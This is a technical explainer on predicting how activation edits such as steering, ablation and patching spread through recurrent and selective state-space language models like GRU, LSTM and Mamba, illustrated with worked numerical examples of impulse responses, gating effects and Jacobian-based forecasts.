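# Predicting how interventions spread through recurrent and state-space models

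## What happens when one activation in a recurrent model is changed?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. After each element, it updates a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, and passes it to the next step. In a language model, the elements are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network uses its state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead stores a record of each past token and accesses them all through a mechanism called attention, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent designs have come back into use because their state does not grow. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that two recurrent layer types, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, are now used alongside attention in large hybrid models.

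Researchers often change an activation, one of a network's internal values, while the network runs. This can show which part of the network produces a behaviour, or it can alter the behaviour. In a recurrent network, the change affects later states because each state depends on the previous one, and it also affects higher layers because each layer feeds the layers above it. How much of this spread can be predicted depends mostly on the rule by which a layer updates its state.

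### The update rules

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, start from the plain recurrent network:

```
h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)
```

Here x_t is the input vector at token t, and h_t is the state after that token. W and U are matrices of learned weights, fixed after training, and f is a smooth bounded function such as tanh, applied to each coordinate separately. Every step overwrites the whole state. A change to h_{t-1} passes through W, which mixes the coordinates, and then through f, which compresses large values. It passes through both again at the next token. Because f is nonlinear, doubling the change rarely doubles the effect.

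Gated networks let old content through more directly. A gate is a computed factor that multiplies a signal and so sets how much of it gets kept, written or read. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two of them:

```
z_t = σ(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t)                  update gate
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t)                  reset gate
h̃_t = tanh(W_h (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + U_h x_t)       candidate
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t
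```

The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The candidate h̃_t is the proposed new content, the update gate z_t sets the mix of old and new, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) swaps z_t and 1 − z_t, so a z_t near 1 means keeping the old state in that paper's equations and writing the candidate in the ones above.

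The long short-term memory (LSTM) splits the memory into a cell c_t, which holds the content, and a hidden state h_t, which the rest of the network receives:

```
f_t, i_t, o_t = σ(linear functions of x_t and h_{t-1})    forget, input and output gates
c̃_t = tanh(linear function of x_t and h_{t-1})
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) uses the form above. Chung and colleagues use a variant whose gates also take the cell state as input, which changes when an edit to the cell state reaches the gates. Suppose someone edits the cell state right after token t−1, when h_{t-1} is already final. The edit changes the variant's gates at token t, but in the form above it first reaches the gates at token t+1, through h_t.

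A linear state-space layer has neither gates nor a squashing function. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built their S4 layer on this recurrence:

```
h_t = Ā h_{t-1} + B̄ x_t
y_t = C h_t
```

The layer handles each channel (one coordinate of its input) separately, so x_t and the output y_t are now single numbers, while h_t is a vector of N numbers. Ā carries the old state forward, B̄ writes the input into it and C reads the output from it. The bars mark discrete-time versions of two continuous-time matrices, A and B, which the layer converts with a step size Δ. Writing the recurrence out gives

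```
y_t = C B̄ x_t + C Ā B̄ x_{t-1} + C Ā² B̄ x_{t-2} + …
```

so an input from k tokens back counts with the weight C Ā^k B̄, whatever the other inputs were. If A is diagonal, the N coordinates of the state decay independently of one another, and each of them is a mode.

A fixed recurrence treats every token alike, which suits text badly, since some tokens deserve remembering and others do not. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, therefore let the step size, the write and the read vary with the current input. The result is a selective state-space model:

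```
h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

A is fixed and diagonal, with negative entries, so each diagonal entry of exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. For a mode whose entry in A is −1, a step size Δ_t of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old value, and a step size of 3 keeps about 5%. Δ_t also scales the write, so a larger step size erases more of the old value and gives the current token more weight.

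The Mamba paper and the released Mamba code use different formulas for the write, which can cause errors in calculations based on them. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the paper uses a rule called zero-order hold, while the code multiplies by Δ_t as above. For the mode with entry −1, the two nearly agree at a step size of 0.1, where the paper's rule gives a factor of 0.095 and the code gives 0.1. At a step size of 3, the paper's rule gives 0.95 and the code gives 3.

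### What the gates read

The GRU and Mamba are closer relatives than their equations suggest. Gu and Dao prove that with a single mode per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the selective recurrence under the paper's write rule becomes

```
g_t = σ(linear function of x_t)
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t
```

The second line is the GRU's mixing rule, but the gate no longer depends on the previous state, h_{t-1}. Mamba's gates depend only on the layer's input, whereas the gates in a GRU or an LSTM also depend on the previous state. This difference explains much of what can and cannot be predicted about how an intervention spreads.

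A one-number example shows why. Let the candidate be zero, so that the new state is the old state times a keep factor k. Let the old state be 1. If k depends only on the input and equals 0.5, the new state is 0.5. Adding 1 to the old state raises the new one by 0.5, and subtracting 1 lowers it by 0.5. Now let k depend on the old state h, with k = σ(2h − 2). At h = 1, k is again 0.5, so the unchanged run is identical. But adding 1 to the old state also raises k to 0.88, so the new state is 1.76, a change of +1.26. Subtracting 1 gives a change of −0.5. Flipping the sign of the edit therefore changes the size of its effect, which could not be predicted from the unchanged run alone.

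Fan and colleagues make the same point using the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how small changes in one set of values alter another. When neither the gate nor the candidate depends on the old state, the Jacobian of one step contains only the keep factors, on its diagonal, so each coordinate of a change shrinks by its own factor and does not affect the others. When they do depend on the old state, the Jacobian also includes the responses of the gate and candidate. The gate's contribution is proportional to the gap between the old state and the candidate, because changing the mix has no effect where the two are equal.

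Designers removed the gates' dependence on the previous hidden state, h_{t-1}, for speed. Feng and colleagues explain that a recurrence of the form v_t = a_t v_{t-1} + b_t can be computed in parallel over a whole sequence if every a_t and b_t is available at the start, but a gate that depends on h_{t-1} can't be computed until h_{t-1} is known. They removed the dependence from their simplified GRU and LSTM for this reason. Some versions of xLSTM, a recent modernised LSTM, still have this dependence.

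The statement that Mamba's gates depend on "the layer's input" needs two qualifications. First, in the original Mamba, Δ_t, B_t and C_t are computed from a signal that has already passed through a short convolution, which blends the current token with a few before it. Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), computes them directly from the block's input. Second, and more importantly, a layer's input is partly the output of the layers below, which depends on those layers' states. Editing the state of layer 10 therefore changes the gates of layer 11, though not those of layer 10. Feng and colleagues mention that stacking layers lets such models recover a dependence on earlier states, but this dependence also makes the effects of an edit harder to predict.

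### Where and how to intervene

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write out a Mamba layer step by step, and the steps serve as a map of the sites. Let u be the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At each token the layer computes:

```
a = W_a u                    project the residual stream
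c = SiLU(conv(a))            blend with the last few tokens
s = SSM(c)                   update the recurrent state and read from it
g = SiLU(W_g u)              compute the output gate
u_new = u + W_o (s ⊙ g)      add the layer's output to the stream
```

The SiLU activation function has no upper bound, so the output gate g can exceed 1. The gate acts after the state and only on the current token. Gu and Dao distinguish this kind of gating from selection because it doesn't affect what the layer carries from one token to the next.

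The same vector added at two of these sites can have quite different consequences.

| Site of the edit | What responds in the same layer and token | How the change reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream below the layer | Content, step size, write, read and output gate | This layer's convolution and state, and the layers above |
| Convolved signal c | In Mamba: content, step size, write and read. In Mamba-2: content only | This layer's state, and the layers above |
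| Step size Δ_t | Decay and write | This layer's state, and the layers above |
| Recurrent state h_t | The readout s, but no gate | This layer's state, and the layers above |
| Output gate g, or the layer's output | Nothing that the layer stores | The layers above only |

Edits to a step size are unusual because their effect depends on what the state holds. An edit that lowers the keep factor from 0.9 to 0.5 removes another 40% of the original state. If the state is empty, the edit changes only the write.

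Steering rescales an activation or state, or adds a chosen vector to it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded in another run. In a small perturbation, the experimenter keeps the change tiny so that derivatives describe its effect well. The experimenter also chooses the size of the change in steering, but the size of an ablation or patch depends on the values the model produced, and it can be large.

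Any of these changes can be made once or at every token, and the choice matters a great deal in a recurrent model. Zeroing the state of a Mamba layer once erases the layer's memory of earlier tokens, but the state starts refilling at the next token. Zeroing it before every token leaves the layer with only the memory that the convolution supplies. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, used both timings. To steer the residual stream, they added a vector at every token position during generation. To steer the state, they added a vector once, at the last token before the model's answer, and the recurrence carried it forward. After one such addition to RWKV-v5, another recurrent language model, using a vector built from the contrast between "Use French" and "Write in English", the model wrote a story in French about a dog.

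### Three routes of spread

With the text held fixed, a change can move forward through tokens and upward through layers, but it cannot affect earlier tokens or lower layers. It moves forward through the recurrent state and, for a few tokens, through the convolution. In Mamba-3, the state update also includes the previous token's input, so an edit to one input enters the state twice, at its own token and at the next. The change moves upward through the residual stream. Each higher layer that receives it writes it into its own state, where it moves forward again and decays at that layer's rate. A change at layer 10 can therefore reach layer 30 fifty tokens later by moving up first and then forward, by moving forward first and then up, or by alternating between the two in many small steps. The effect measured at layer 30 combines all these paths.

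In hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, a change can also reach later tokens through attention. One 2.7-billion-parameter model in *Transformers are SSMs* has 58 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. An attention layer above the edit stores altered keys and values for the edited token, and later tokens can attend to these directly, without the change decaying in between.

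The third route is through generated text. A language model chooses each token from its output probabilities, then takes that token as its next input. If the edit changes the choice, the new token enters at the bottom of the network and affects every layer, including those below the edit, and changes all the gates. A small edit may have no effect by this route, because it must change which token is chosen. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and the edit lowers that token's probability from 45% to 40%. If the next most likely token is at 30%, the output stays the same and nothing feeds back. If it is at 42%, the model picks it instead, and the edited and unedited runs continue from different texts.

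Once the first few French words were in the text, they would probably have kept the story in French by themselves, so the story's language at the hundredth word is poor evidence that the added vector was still present in the state. Testing this would require feeding the same text to the edited and unedited models and comparing their states.

### Measuring an effect and forecasting it

The measured effect of an intervention is the difference between a run with the intervention and a run without it. Both runs must use the same weights and input and, if the model is generating, either a fixed text or the same random choices. The experimenter also has to specify whether the difference is measured in the state, a layer's output, or the final probabilities.

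Sharma and colleagues give a typical procedure, with patching as the intervention. They run Mamba-2.8b on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and record its activations. Next they run it with the subject swapped for Pelé, which makes the answer soccer. Then they repeat the Pelé run with one activation replaced by its recorded value from the Jordan run, and let the rest of the computation proceed, so that everything downstream of the patch can change. With p as the probability of "basketball", they define the indirect effect as

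```
IE = (p_patched − p_swapped) / (p_original − p_swapped)
```

The numerator is the measured effect. The denominator rescales it so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the original probability. The measurement covers only the next token, so it excludes any effect from feeding generated tokens back into the model.

A forecast is an estimate of an intervention's measured effect, made without running the intervened model. It can use the weights, values recorded in the unchanged run, or responses to other interventions. For example, a frozen-gate forecast keeps every gate at its recorded value, and a first-order forecast allows for small movements of the gates. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, checks a forecast against a measurement. He uses recorded signals to compute how far a layer's output would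 move if some of its modes were dropped, then drops them in the running layer. Over 4,464 configurations, the two figures typically differ by about one part in a million. This agreement covers only the output of the layer's own state-space computation, and he has to run the whole model to find the effect on its predictions.

Running the model is more trustworthy than predicting the result, and for a handful of interventions there is little reason to do anything else. But there can be too many candidates to run. A model with 64 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 64,000 places to edit the residual stream, and each edit can also vary in direction and strength. The 16 modes in a single Mamba channel can be deleted in 65,536 different combinations, and Bhattacharya's calculation covers them all from one pass.

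Forecasting can also help find side effects. A rerun shows them only in the quantities that the experimenter thought to check. When Sharma and colleagues edit a fact into Mamba's weights, for example, they use a separate set of prompts to test whether facts about similar subjects have survived. A forecast of how the whole state will move can flag a disturbance that the test prompts miss, but only as far as the forecast is accurate.

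An inaccurate forecast is also useful if we know what it leaves out. In the one-number example above, a forecast that holds the gate at 0.5 predicts a change of 0.5, but the rerun gives 1.26. The forecast leaves out only the gate's response to the edit, so the difference of 0.76 measures that response.

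## When does an impulse response predict the effect exactly?

Holding the gates fixed can make a forecast wrong only if the edit would have changed them. A fixed linear recurrence has no gates, so it cannot have this error. An example is the S4 recurrence, h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t with output y_t = C h_t, now written without the bars.

Run the layer twice on the same inputs, but add 1 to the input at token s in the second run. Let d_t be the second run's state at token t minus the first run's. Subtracting one recurrence from the other cancels every input except the added 1:

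```
d_s = B
d_t = A d_{t-1}      for t > s
```

After k tokens the states differ by A^k B, so the outputs differ by C A^k B. The sequence C B, C A B, C A² B, … is the layer's impulse response. Song, Chen and Wang (2026) call it the temporal kernel in *Elastic Selective Spectral Hybrids for Train-Once, Export-Many Budgeted Inference*. If the experimenter instead adds a vector v directly to the state, the change does not pass through B, and the outputs differ by C A^k v.

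Neither formula contains anything from the unedited run, so the response is the same for every text, whether the edit is made at token 5 or token 500. Doubling an edit doubles its effect, and the effect of two edits together is the sum of their separate effects, which engineers call superposition. Measuring the response to one pulse is therefore enough to predict the effect of any series of additions to that input. For additions to a state of N numbers, N pulses are enough.

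*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) explains that in a linear network, the input weights (B) set the direction in which an input moves the activity. The output responds only to movement along the readout weights (C), so a change at right angles to them doesn't affect it. In a recurrent layer, such a change may still affect the output at a later token, because A can turn it towards the readout.

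### Path sums and the total response

The entry in row i and column j of A is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The same entry of A^k is a sum over all routes of k steps from j to i, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Take two units with

```
A = | 0.9   0   |
    | 0.5   0.5 |
```

At each step, unit 1 keeps 90% of its value and also sends half of it to unit 2. Unit 2 keeps half of its own value and sends nothing back. Raise unit 1 by 1, once. Three steps later, the change has reached unit 2 by three routes:

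```
stay in 1, stay in 1, cross     0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405
stay in 1, cross, stay in 2     0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225
cross, stay in 2, stay in 2     0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

sum = 0.755
```

The table follows this single change over time, next to the effect of adding 1 to unit 1 at every step.

| Steps since the first addition | One addition: unit 1 | One addition: unit 2 | Constant steering: unit 1 | Constant steering: unit 2 |
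|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 3.44 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.742 | 4.10 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.435 | 6.86 | 6.08 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 9.95 | 9.94 |
| In the end | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After the single addition, unit 2 rises for three steps before it starts to fall. It rises even though every weight is below 1, because unit 1 is still adding to it. A readout of unit 2 alone would show no effect at first and the largest effect three steps later.

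To get the total response, add up the effects at all steps. Most terms cancel in the product

```
(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + A^n) = I − A^{n+1}
```

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. If A^{n+1} shrinks to zero as n grows, the infinite sum equals (I − A)^{-1}. In the example this is

```
(I − A)^{-1} = | 10   0 |
               | 10   2 |
```

The first column is the total response to the single change in unit 1. The total is 10 in unit 1, including the original change of 1, and 10 in unit 2, which is the sum of the series 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.755 + 0.742 + ….

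The same matrix gives the settled effect of constant steering. Adding v at every step starts a new pulse each time, and by superposition the effects of these pulses add up, so the change approaches (I − A)^{-1} v. This limit also solves d = A d + v, the condition for the change to stay the same from step to step. Steering unit 1 by 1 at every step eventually shifts both units by 10, but after eleven additions they have moved by only 6.86 and 6.08. Someone who steers for a short passage and measures at the end of it will see less than the formula gives.

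The formula is valid only if A^n shrinks to zero, which requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which A stretches a direction that it does not turn.) If a unit keeps all of its value at each step, constant steering accumulates without limit. If it keeps 110%, the formula gives 1/(1 − 1.1) = −10, while the real effect is positive and grows forever. Because the formula can give a finite answer even when it is invalid, the eigenvalues need to be checked first.

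When A is diagonal, a change to one mode stays in that mode. A mode with keep factor a has a total response of 1/(1 − a), which is 10 for a = 0.9 and 100 for a = 0.99. This total is also the settled effect of constant steering, so forecasts for slow modes are sensitive to small errors in a. If the true factor is 0.995 rather than 0.99, the settled effect is 200 rather than 100.

### Responses that depend on the text

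In a selective layer A, B and C change from token to token. The same subtraction now gives a product of different matrices where the fixed layer had a power of one matrix. A unit change in what the layer writes at token s, with all the gates held, alters the output at token t by

```
C_t A_t A_{t-1} … A_{s+1} B_s
```

*Transformers are SSMs* derives this by induction from the first token. If all the matrices are equal, it reduces to C A^{t−s} B.

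In Mamba each factor is exp(Δ_t A) with a diagonal A, so the product depends only on the sum of the step sizes between the two tokens. For a mode whose entry in A is −1, 37% of a change remains after ten tokens with a step size of 0.1. If one of the ten has a step size of 3 instead, 2% remains, whichever token it is. Because the response depends on which tokens come between s and t, as well as how many, a response measured in one text does not apply to another text, or even to another position in the same text.

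Mamba's keep factors all lie between 0 and 1, so a change to the state shrinks at every token. Its effect on the output doesn't have to shrink steadily, because C_t also varies from token to token. A change that barely affects the output at earlier tokens can affect it more at a later token where C_t has a large entry.

In some newer layers the modes rotate as they decay. Song and colleagues built a layer in which the decay depends on the input but the rotation angle per token is fixed. Multiplying the per-token factors over many tokens then gives a decay that depends on the text and a rotation that depends only on the number of tokens. We can therefore predict the distance at which a mode's response will change sign without seeing the text, but we need the text to predict how large the response will be.

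### The hidden-attention matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, collect the responses of one channel into a matrix, with a row for each output token and a column for each input token:

```
y = α x
α_ij = C_i A_i … A_{j+1} B_j      for j ≤ i, otherwise 0
```

Ali and colleagues read α_ij as the influence of x_j on y_i. The name "hidden attention" comes from the transformer's attention layer, which also computes each output as a weighted sum over tokens, with weights that depend on the text. A transformer passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes each row sum to 1. Mamba has no softmax here, so an entry can be negative and a row can sum to any value. Mamba also has far more of these matrices, because every channel has its own. In their example, a small vision Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has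 3 attention heads. Each channel's matrix is a sum of one matrix per mode.

Here is the matrix for three tokens and a single mode with entry −1, using the write rule of the released code. B and C are 1 throughout, and the step sizes are 0.5, 0.1 and 2:

```
        x_1     x_2     x_3
y_1     0.50    0       0
y_2     0.45    0.10    0
y_3     0.06    0.01    2.00
```

The third token's large step size has erased most of what the first two wrote.

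Multiplying the matrix by the inputs returns the outputs of the recorded run exactly. The matrix also predicts the effect of an edit, for example that raising x_1 by 1 will raise y_3 by 0.06, but only if the edit leaves the matrix unchanged. In S4 every edit does, because the matrix is constant. In Mamba the matrix is a function of the input, as Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) stress in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*. An edit at token j that reaches the gates can therefore change every entry that is both in row j or below and in column j or to its left. In the example, an edit to x_3 can change the 0.06 and the 0.01 as well as the 2.00, so it can change the weight of x_1 in y_3 even though x_1 was not edited.

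The matrix can also include parts of the layer outside the recurrence. Zimerman and colleagues write the SiLU activation as SiLU(z) = σ(z) · z, so once σ(z) is recorded, the activation is multiplication by a known value. The output gate is also a multiplication, and the convolution is already a matrix. Multiplying these together with the recurrence's matrix gives one matrix for the block that reproduces the recorded output.

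Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, want to pass each token's contribution through the activation separately. This can't be done exactly, because the convolution adds several tokens together before SiLU acts on the sum. For example, SiLU(1 + 1) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Of the approximations they tried, applying SiLU to each token's piece gave the smallest error. They also trained a version of Mamba without this activation, for which the decomposition is exact.

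Their test on a copying task, where the right source token is known, suggests that the parts around the recurrence matter. For Mamba-2, the best variant of their method reached an area under the curve of 0.98, against 0.79 for the hidden-attention matrix. The area under the curve is roughly the chance that a true source token scores higher than another token. Forecasting an edit is a different task, because a method can rank the tokens correctly and still get the size of every effect wrong.

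### Why a state edit leaves the gates alone

The forecast is exact for edits that leave the matrix unchanged. One such edit adds a vector v to the recurrent state of layer L just after the layer has processed token s, with the tokens held fixed.

The layers below L receive nothing from L, so their outputs are the same in both runs. Layer L therefore gets the same input at every token. Mamba computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from that input alone, so these are the same in both runs too. Writing h' for the edited state, the two runs obey

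```
h_t  = A_t h_{t-1}  + B_t x_t
h'_t = A_t h'_{t-1} + B_t x_t
```

with identical A_t, B_t and x_t. The writes cancel when one line is subtracted from the other, and for every later token t

```
h'_t − h_t = A_t A_{t-1} … A_{s+1} v
y'_t − y_t = C_t A_t A_{t-1} … A_{s+1} v
```

Everything on the right except v, which the experimenter chose, comes from the unchanged run. The frozen-gate forecast of the layer's state-space output therefore equals the measured effect. This holds for a v of any size and for any distance from s to t. *WriteSAE* (2026) uses the same subtraction for Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix, and every later write cancels there too.

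In the original Mamba, the prediction is also exact for the layer's whole addition to the residual stream, as long as the text is fixed. The layer computes this addition by multiplying y_t by its output gate and then by a fixed matrix, and the edit changes neither. Bhattacharya describes such a layer as linear time-varying along each run, meaning that the rule is linear in the state but its coefficients change with the token. When he rebuilt the outputs of Mamba layers from recorded signals, they matched the reference code to within 2.3 parts in ten million, which is about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic.

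The result also covers ablation and patching, since v can be large. Zeroing the state once is the same as adding v = −h_s, and patching in a state from another run is the same as adding v equal to that state minus h_s.

The effects of rescaling the state at several tokens cannot be forecast separately and then added. Suppose someone halves the state at two different tokens. Apart from the normal decay, a quarter of what the state held before the first halving survives. Adding separate forecasts would predict that none of it survives, because each halving is forecast to remove half of the original. The size of the second edit depends on the first, which has already changed the state. Stepping through the recurrence with the recorded gates and applying each halving at its token makes the forecast exact again.

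An impulse response also predicts the effect of some input edits exactly. Changing Mamba-2's convolved signal at token s doesn't change any of the gates, so the hidden-attention matrix's column for token s exactly predicts the effect on the state-space output. (If the layer also passes the signal directly to the output through a fixed weight D, the prediction needs one extra term at token s.) The original Mamba computes its gates from this same signal, so the experimenter would have to change only the copy that enters the write, not the copy used to compute the gates.

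The proof fails for architectures in which the state feeds the gates. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) replaces Mamba's rule with one that computes the step size from the previous state. An edit then changes A_t and B_t at the very next token, and the subtraction leaves two extra terms:

```
d_t = A_t d_{t-1} + (A'_t − A_t) h'_{t-1} + (B'_t − B_t) x_t
```

The primes mark values from the edited run, which a forecast from the unchanged run doesn't have. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares three models that differ only in whether the gate depends on the input, the state, or both. In the state-gated model, each coordinate of the state still depends only on its own past and the current input. An edit to one coordinate therefore stays in that coordinate, as it does in Mamba, but the effect is no longer proportional to the edit's size.

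### What ends the exactness

Mamba-2 has a normalisation step after the output gate, which Dao and Gu added because larger models tended to become unstable in training. It divides each channel in a group by the group's root mean square. If two channels hold 3 and 4, their root mean square is 3.54 and the outputs are 0.85 and 1.13. If a state edit then raises the first channel from 3 to 6, the root mean square becomes 5.10 and the outputs become 1.18 and 0.78. A forecast that kept the old divisor would give 1.70 and 1.13, overstating the change in the first channel and missing the change in the second, which the edit affects only through the shared divisor.

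Pitorro and Treviso treat the normalisation as linear once its input is known, and Zimerman and colleagues likewise put the recorded divisors into their matrix. Both steps are correct for explaining a completed run, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires computing the divisor from the edited values. This is easy within the edited layer, because the forecast gives the exact values that enter the normalisation, and one can then apply the real normalisation to them. The result is exact without rerunning the model, but the combined effect of two edits is no longer the sum of their separate effects.

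The layers above are harder to predict because their gates respond to the edit. A frozen-gate forecast can therefore still be exact in layer L ten thousand tokens after the edit, but wrong in layer L+1 at the first token where the change appears. In a hybrid model, an attention layer above the edit also recomputes its attention weights. The proof does not cover forecasts of the model's final probabilities, because those probabilities depend on these layers.

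Steering the residual stream below a layer causes the same difficulty inside the layer. For example, if the earlier mode with entry −1 has B = 1, a state of 2, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.5, its new state is 0.607 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.71. With the gates frozen, raising the input by 1 should raise the new state by 0.5. But if the larger input also raises the step size to 1, the new state is 0.368 × 2 + 1 × 2 ≈ 2.74, a rise of about 1.02.

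If the state had held 8 instead of 2, the same edit would have lowered the new state by 0.41, because the larger step size erases more old content than the larger input adds. The frozen-gate forecast is an increase of 0.5 in both cases, so it has the wrong sign when the state holds 8. Editing the state directly avoids this error only while the text is fixed, because a different generated token would also change the gates of layer L.

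## What can the weights and Jacobians of a nonlinear network predict?

A plain recurrent network has no gates to hold fixed, but its weights alone only partly predict how an intervention spreads. How much of a change passes through a nonlinearity such as tanh also depends on each unit's current input.

### Four forecasts for one edit

Take the network h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), and let a_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t be the summed inputs in the unchanged run. If an edit has moved the previous state by d_{t-1}, the new state moves by

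```
d_t = f(a_t + W d_{t-1}) − f(a_t)
```

This is exact, but computing it at every token amounts to running the edited network. For a small edit, we can expand f around a_t, unit by unit:

```
d_t = D_t W d_{t-1} + terms in the square of the edit and higher
```

D_t is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of f at each unit's summed input, and J_t = D_t W is the Jacobian of the step. Dropping the higher terms and repeating the step from the edited token s gives the first-order forecast:

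```
d_t ≈ J_t J_{t-1} … J_{s+1} d_s
```

The formula has the same form as the exact one for a state edit in Mamba, where the edit leaves every factor unchanged. In a nonlinear network, the edit changes the slopes, and the formula omits that change. Halving a small edit halves its effect and cuts the formula's error to about a quarter.

The slopes can matter more than the weights. If a connection of weight 2 feeds a tanh unit whose summed input is 3, the unit's output is already 0.995 and can't exceed 1, so the slope is only about 0.01. A small change in the sending unit then changes the receiving unit by about 0.02 times as much. A connection of weight 0.1 into a tanh unit with a summed input of 0, where the slope is 1, transmits about five times as much.

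The slope is accurate only for small changes, though. Lowering the sending unit by 1 reduces the summed input from 3 to 1 and the output by 0.23, about twelve times the first-order prediction. Raising the sending unit by 1 increases the output by only 0.005. A saturated unit can therefore have small Jacobian entries and still respond strongly to an ablation that removes the input saturating it.

There are cheaper forecasts than the full product. One can use powers of the raw weight matrix, scale the weights by each unit's average slope, or use the Jacobian at a fixed point, a state that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is constant. A single unit is enough to compare them:

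```
h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t-1} + x_t)
```

Without input, this unit has stable fixed points at 0.86 and −0.86 and an unstable one at 0. We start it at 0.86 and give it the inputs 0, −1.2 and 0. The second input pulls it out of saturation, so the slope rises from 0.26 at the first step to 0.99 at the second and 0.98 at the third. The table shows what each method predicts for the state after the third step if we change the starting state by 0.1 in either direction.

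| Forecast | What it needs | Factor over three steps | Change after +0.1 | Change after −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | The weight | 1.5³ = 3.38 | +0.338 | −0.338 |
| Weight times average slope | Slopes from a recorded run | 1.12³ = 1.40 | +0.140 | −0.140 |
| Jacobian at the fixed point 0.86 | A search for fixed points | 0.394³ = 0.061 | +0.006 | −0.006 |
| Product of Jacobians along the run | A Jacobian for every token of this text | 0.394 × 1.488 × 1.474 = 0.865 | +0.087 | −0.087 |
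| Measured effect | A rerun for each edit | | +0.075 | −0.100 |

The raw weight greatly overstates the effect. The fixed-point forecast is far too small because the second input moves the unit away from the fixed point. The product along the run comes closest, but it can't reproduce the difference between the two signs.

A larger edit can make the first-order forecast fail completely. If we subtract 0.5 from the starting state, the unit is below zero after the second input and then settles at −0.86, while the unchanged run returns to 0.86. The difference between the runs is then −1.72. The forecast difference shrinks to zero, because the unchanged run returns to a state where each step multiplies a small change by 0.39.

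In a GRU or LSTM, the first-order forecast also includes the response of the gates. In the earlier one-number example with the keep factor σ(2h − 2), this response adds 0.5 to the frozen-gate factor of 0.5. For an edit of +1, the first-order forecast is therefore +1, which is closer to the measured effect of +1.26 than the frozen-gate forecast of +0.5. For an edit of −1, the frozen-gate forecast matches the measured effect of −0.5, but the first-order forecast is −1. Including the gates' response guarantees a better forecast only for small edits.

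Carrying one edit forward through the Jacobians takes about as much computation as rerunning the network, but a single backward pass ranks small edits at all earlier tokens by their effect on one output. The pass starts with the gradient of that output at token t with respect to the state, written as a row vector, and multiplies it by J_t, then J_{t-1}, and so on. At each earlier token, the resulting row gives the sensitivity of the output to every coordinate of the state. Training uses the same calculation to compute gradients.

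### Linearising around fixed points

The product of Jacobians is specific to one text. If a network spends most of its time near a fixed point, one Jacobian can replace the whole product, and the forecast becomes a matrix power again. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, explain that this is reasonable when the linear response to the edit outweighs both the network's own drift at the chosen point and the second-order term. There is no drift at a fixed point, so sufficiently small edits usually meet both conditions. At a slow point, where the drift is small but not zero, edits must be large enough for the linear response to exceed the drift and small enough to keep the second-order term down.

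Sussillo and Barak find these points by minimising the squared speed of the network's state, starting from many states the network visited while doing its task. Running the network forwards would find only the stable points, but the minimisation also finds saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few.

Sussillo and Barak's first large example is a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits. A brief pulse on an input sets the matching bit to +1 or −1, and the network must hold all three until the next pulse. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable and correspond to the eight possible memories, two have four unstable directions each, and the others are saddles with one unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak then varied the size of a pulse that normally flips one bit. As they increased it, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed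 into the new memory. Finding the saddle therefore shows where the threshold between the two memories lies. The Jacobian at the original memory contains no information about that threshold, so it would have predicted that the effect of every pulse decays, whatever its size.

Linearisation can also be useful far from the point where it was made. A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. During each wave, the network's state circled a fixed point at a considerable distance, and the rotation rate given by the Jacobian at that point agreed well with the wave's frequency. However, a correct frequency doesn't give the size of the response to an edit.

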